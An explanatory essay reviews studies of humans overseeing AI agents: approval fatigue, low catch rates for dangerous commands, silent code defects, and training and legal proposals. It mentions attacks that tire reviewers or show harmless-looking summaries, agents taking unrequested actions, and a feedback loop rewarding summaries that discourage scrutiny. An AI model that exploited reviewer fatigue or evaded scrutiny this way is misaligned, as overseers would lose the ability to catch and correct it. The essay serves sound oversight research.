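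Approving commands is the part of the job most like a classic vigilance task. The requests are frequent and nearly all harmless, a dangerous one comes at an unpredictable moment, and nobody tells reviewers about the ones they missed. But a request stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it, whereas the double jump in Mackworth's clock test was over in a second. Reviewing finished work is much less like a vigilance task, because the reviewer has to work out what could be wrong, and a failure may look like a success.

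Some failures may also be caused deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Approvals over a session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

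Most of the problem was there from the start, when testers already missed five dangerous commands in six. The later decline, which looks like a steep vigilance decrement, is hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. Real users refuse about 3 percent of all requests. If testers refused 3 percent of safe commands early on and 0.5 percent later, their d' stayed at about 0.9 and only their criterion changed. A d' that low for a clearly dangerous command suggests that most of them weren't reading the requests.

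Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk, so real users may do better. But Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point turned off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

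People monitor better when they expect problems. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and over some 40,000 runs players missed one in three. This fits the finding that baggage screeners miss fewer threats when threats are common, although the players, unlike Anthropic's testers, also knew they were looking for threats. Misses fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end of a run, but time was running out by then, so either haste or fatigue could explain the rise.

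Expecting trouble also led players to refuse many safe commands. For example, 45 percent blocked the routine deletion of a build folder.

### What a catch rate means for a session

The more bad actions an agent attempts in a session, the more likely a reviewer is to miss at least one. If the reviewer catches a share h of bad actions, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, the chance of missing at least one of n is 1 − hⁿ, or 1 − h² for two.

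| Share of bad actions caught | Chance of missing at least one of two | Chance of missing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 67% |
| 65% | 58% | 88% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 98% | Nearly 100% |

A reviewer who catches 80 percent of bad actions at the start of a session and 65 percent at the end, and who meets one at each point, has a 48 percent chance of missing at least one if the two outcomes are independent. In practice they are probably linked. Both actions may follow from the same mistaken plan, so a reviewer who accepts the first is likely to accept the second, and one who catches the first will look harder for another. Misses would then be concentrated in fewer sessions.

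A reviewer who is asked about more actions can end up stopping fewer bad ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model to argue that the safest system asks about only some of an agent's actions, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. If a filter forwards 80 percent of bad actions and keeps requests few enough that the reviewer catches 17 percent of those actions, the reviewer stops about 14 percent of all bad actions. If the system asks about everything and the catch rate falls to 5 percent, the reviewer stops only 5 percent.

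A human reviewer may also add little to an automated check if both tend to misjudge the same actions. In Anthropic's study, the check let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers had refused only 6 of them. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone.

### When a bad action looks reasonable

Showing people fewer requests, a larger share of which deserve refusal, may not help them catch more of the bad ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action and approved 40 percent of the unrequested ones. Another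 group saw only the ten requests that an automated reviewer sent to them, including all seven unrequested actions, and approved 46 percent of the unrequested ones.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested. Overall, they blocked fewer of these actions than the people who decided case by case, though Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended.

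The study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. When people decided on every action, they approved 88 percent of calls to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21 percent of public posts about their travels. They seem to have judged whether an action was helpful or harmful, not whether they had requested it. Training in alertness would not change that, though a clear instruction about what to check might.

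Logs and summaries have a similar weakness. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies in which people checked a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium's annual passes ended with a wrong answer. In the last, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not noticeably improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. That study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach had been reasonable.

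Supervisors may also look only where the agent looks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Oversight during repeated work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on how oversight changes from task to task. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one that visibly failed the supplied checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The order varied between people. Everyone was told beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee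 a correct program. After the first round, they saw how their three programs had done.

People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 percent). Performance rose during the session, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. About 91 percent of people did some checking of their own in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice with the tasks could explain some of the gain. One participant also said the first results had made him suspect a trap. That suspicion might fade on the job, where agents may not leave a hidden defect in every third piece of work.

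The researchers also traced where each attempt to find a silent defect broke down.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Two more people fixed a defect without a targeted test.) In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero. Most people tried and still failed, usually because they tested the wrong thing, so telling them to be more careful would have helped little.

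People were also poor judges of their own success. They gave a confidence rating after 43 of their misses, and in 34 of those cases the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people. The evidence may be weaker than that. If the extra care had simply worn off, these six should have done about as well as people who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round, who fixed 39 percent. They fixed only 9 percent, which suggests bad luck or weaker programmers. The two counts also add up to 13 fixes, while the paper's overall rate for defects that followed a failure implies 14.

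### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Bainbridge's argument that automation takes away the practice operators need. A person who delegates work to an agent has fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build knowledge. Meanwhile, the work becomes harder to judge because the agent produces more material than anyone can read, and repeated requests for approval wear down the person's attention.

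Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer's fatigue could affect the agents too. Developers often train and evaluate models on people's reactions, and a tired overseer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries. If developers count those approvals as success, training will favour summaries that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and give no evidence that it has happened.

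Their argument combines changes over very different periods. The vigilance decrement is a loss of attention during a session, and a break can reverse it. A break would not reverse a loss of skill over months. As evidence of skill loss, they cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which reported a risk that endoscopists lose skill after exposure to AI, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. An observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes in the clinics, and brain activity during essay writing is only indirect evidence about missed errors.

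Evidence from developers is mixed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned developers twice. One recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, while others described a growing burden of checking. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that people reacted more slowly while working with AI-assisted code, a sign of higher mental workload. The slower reactions support the claim that reviewing is tiring but don't establish that anyone's skill declined.

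Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Dissanayake found that people who regularly delegated work to agents were no better at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did, so experience alone doesn't seem to produce adaptation. But participants improved a lot after one round of feedback, so people may adapt if someone tells them what they missed.

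### The evidence behind the proposed training

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they can still judge it. The evidence that skill matters is fairly good. In Dissanayake's study, beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though participants rated their own skill and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Skill may not carry over to unfamiliar work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which Mitchell and colleagues cite, draws on interviews with 17 developers, including an experienced programmer who relied too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar language.

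There is much less evidence that unaided practice preserves this skill in people who use agents every day. For the exercise itself, Mitchell and colleagues cite a paper on AI's harms to workers and an editorial in *Nature Medicine*, but no trial that assigned people to practise. Skill may also be insufficient, as it was for most of the Berlin students.

Second, they propose training in critical evaluation, which would teach people what errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. They cite a study of AI use and critical thinking by Gerlich, which did not test such a course. Dissanayake's experiment gives a better reason to try it, because it identifies what people failed to do. A course could have trainees list the requirements the supplied checks don't cover, write a test for each, and find out which defects they missed.

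The browser game suggests a similar lesson for approving commands. The command that players missed most often ran a harmless-sounding script that sent data to an outside server, and 65 percent approved it although the log above the request showed the script's contents. Players missed only 12 percent of obviously destructive commands. Teaching people that a script with a familiar name can run any command would take minutes, but this helps only if they then read the log.

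The third proposal, self-monitoring, teaches people to notice when their attention is flagging. It is the closest to mindfulness training, and trials of mindfulness courses give little reason to expect a slower decline. The people who were highly confident in their judgements when they missed defects would also have seen no reason to monitor themselves more closely. In interviews before the main experiment, several people told Dissanayake's team that they had recognised careless checking only after something went wrong.

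People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. These averaged 4.1 out of 5 when people caught a silent defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Among 16 people who caught one and missed the other, ten gave the higher rating to the one they caught. "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" may therefore be a better question than "Am I sure?" Timing the check might work just as well, since people spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed.

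Planted errors have the best evidence from studies of people. Mitchell and colleagues class them as monitoring and suggest that someone who misses them could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They cite research on the planted threats used in baggage screening. Anthropic's experiment used a planted command, which shows that the same method works for approvals.

An employer would need about 50 planted errors per reviewer to distinguish someone who catches 80 percent from someone who catches 65 percent, if it wants to detect the weaker reviewer four times in five and wrongly flag the better one no more than one time in twenty. The errors must also resemble real ones. Plausible defects in code are harder to invent than pictures of guns, and a system must remove every one before anyone uses the program. If the planted errors are all destructive commands, reviewers may learn to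 catch those and still approve theft of their passwords, just as the Berlin students learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such data could become a tool for judging employees, which would give people a reason to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal requirements. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

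These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, set their start dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Providers and users of any AI system must already take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this separate duty an "obligation of means", so an organisation must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands will usually come under this duty and not under Article 14.

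Explaining automation bias to reviewers might reduce some errors, but only modestly. Among the flight-simulator students, it cut commission errors, such as following a wrong instruction, by about a third and had no detectable effect on omissions. Approving a bad command is more like a commission error, so a briefing might help there. If it prevented a third of the misses among Anthropic's testers, they would still have missed 58 percent of the dangerous commands. It would probably help less with a silent defect, where nothing prompts the reviewer to doubt the work.

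Dissanayake's participants were warned that a program could pass the checks and still be incorrect, which is more useful than a general warning about bias. They still left 72 percent of the silent defects unfixed in the first round, before they saw their results. An employer who gave staff a similar warning might well satisfy the literacy duty, but practice on realistic work with hidden defects, followed by feedback on what each person missed, has a better chance of changing what they catch.
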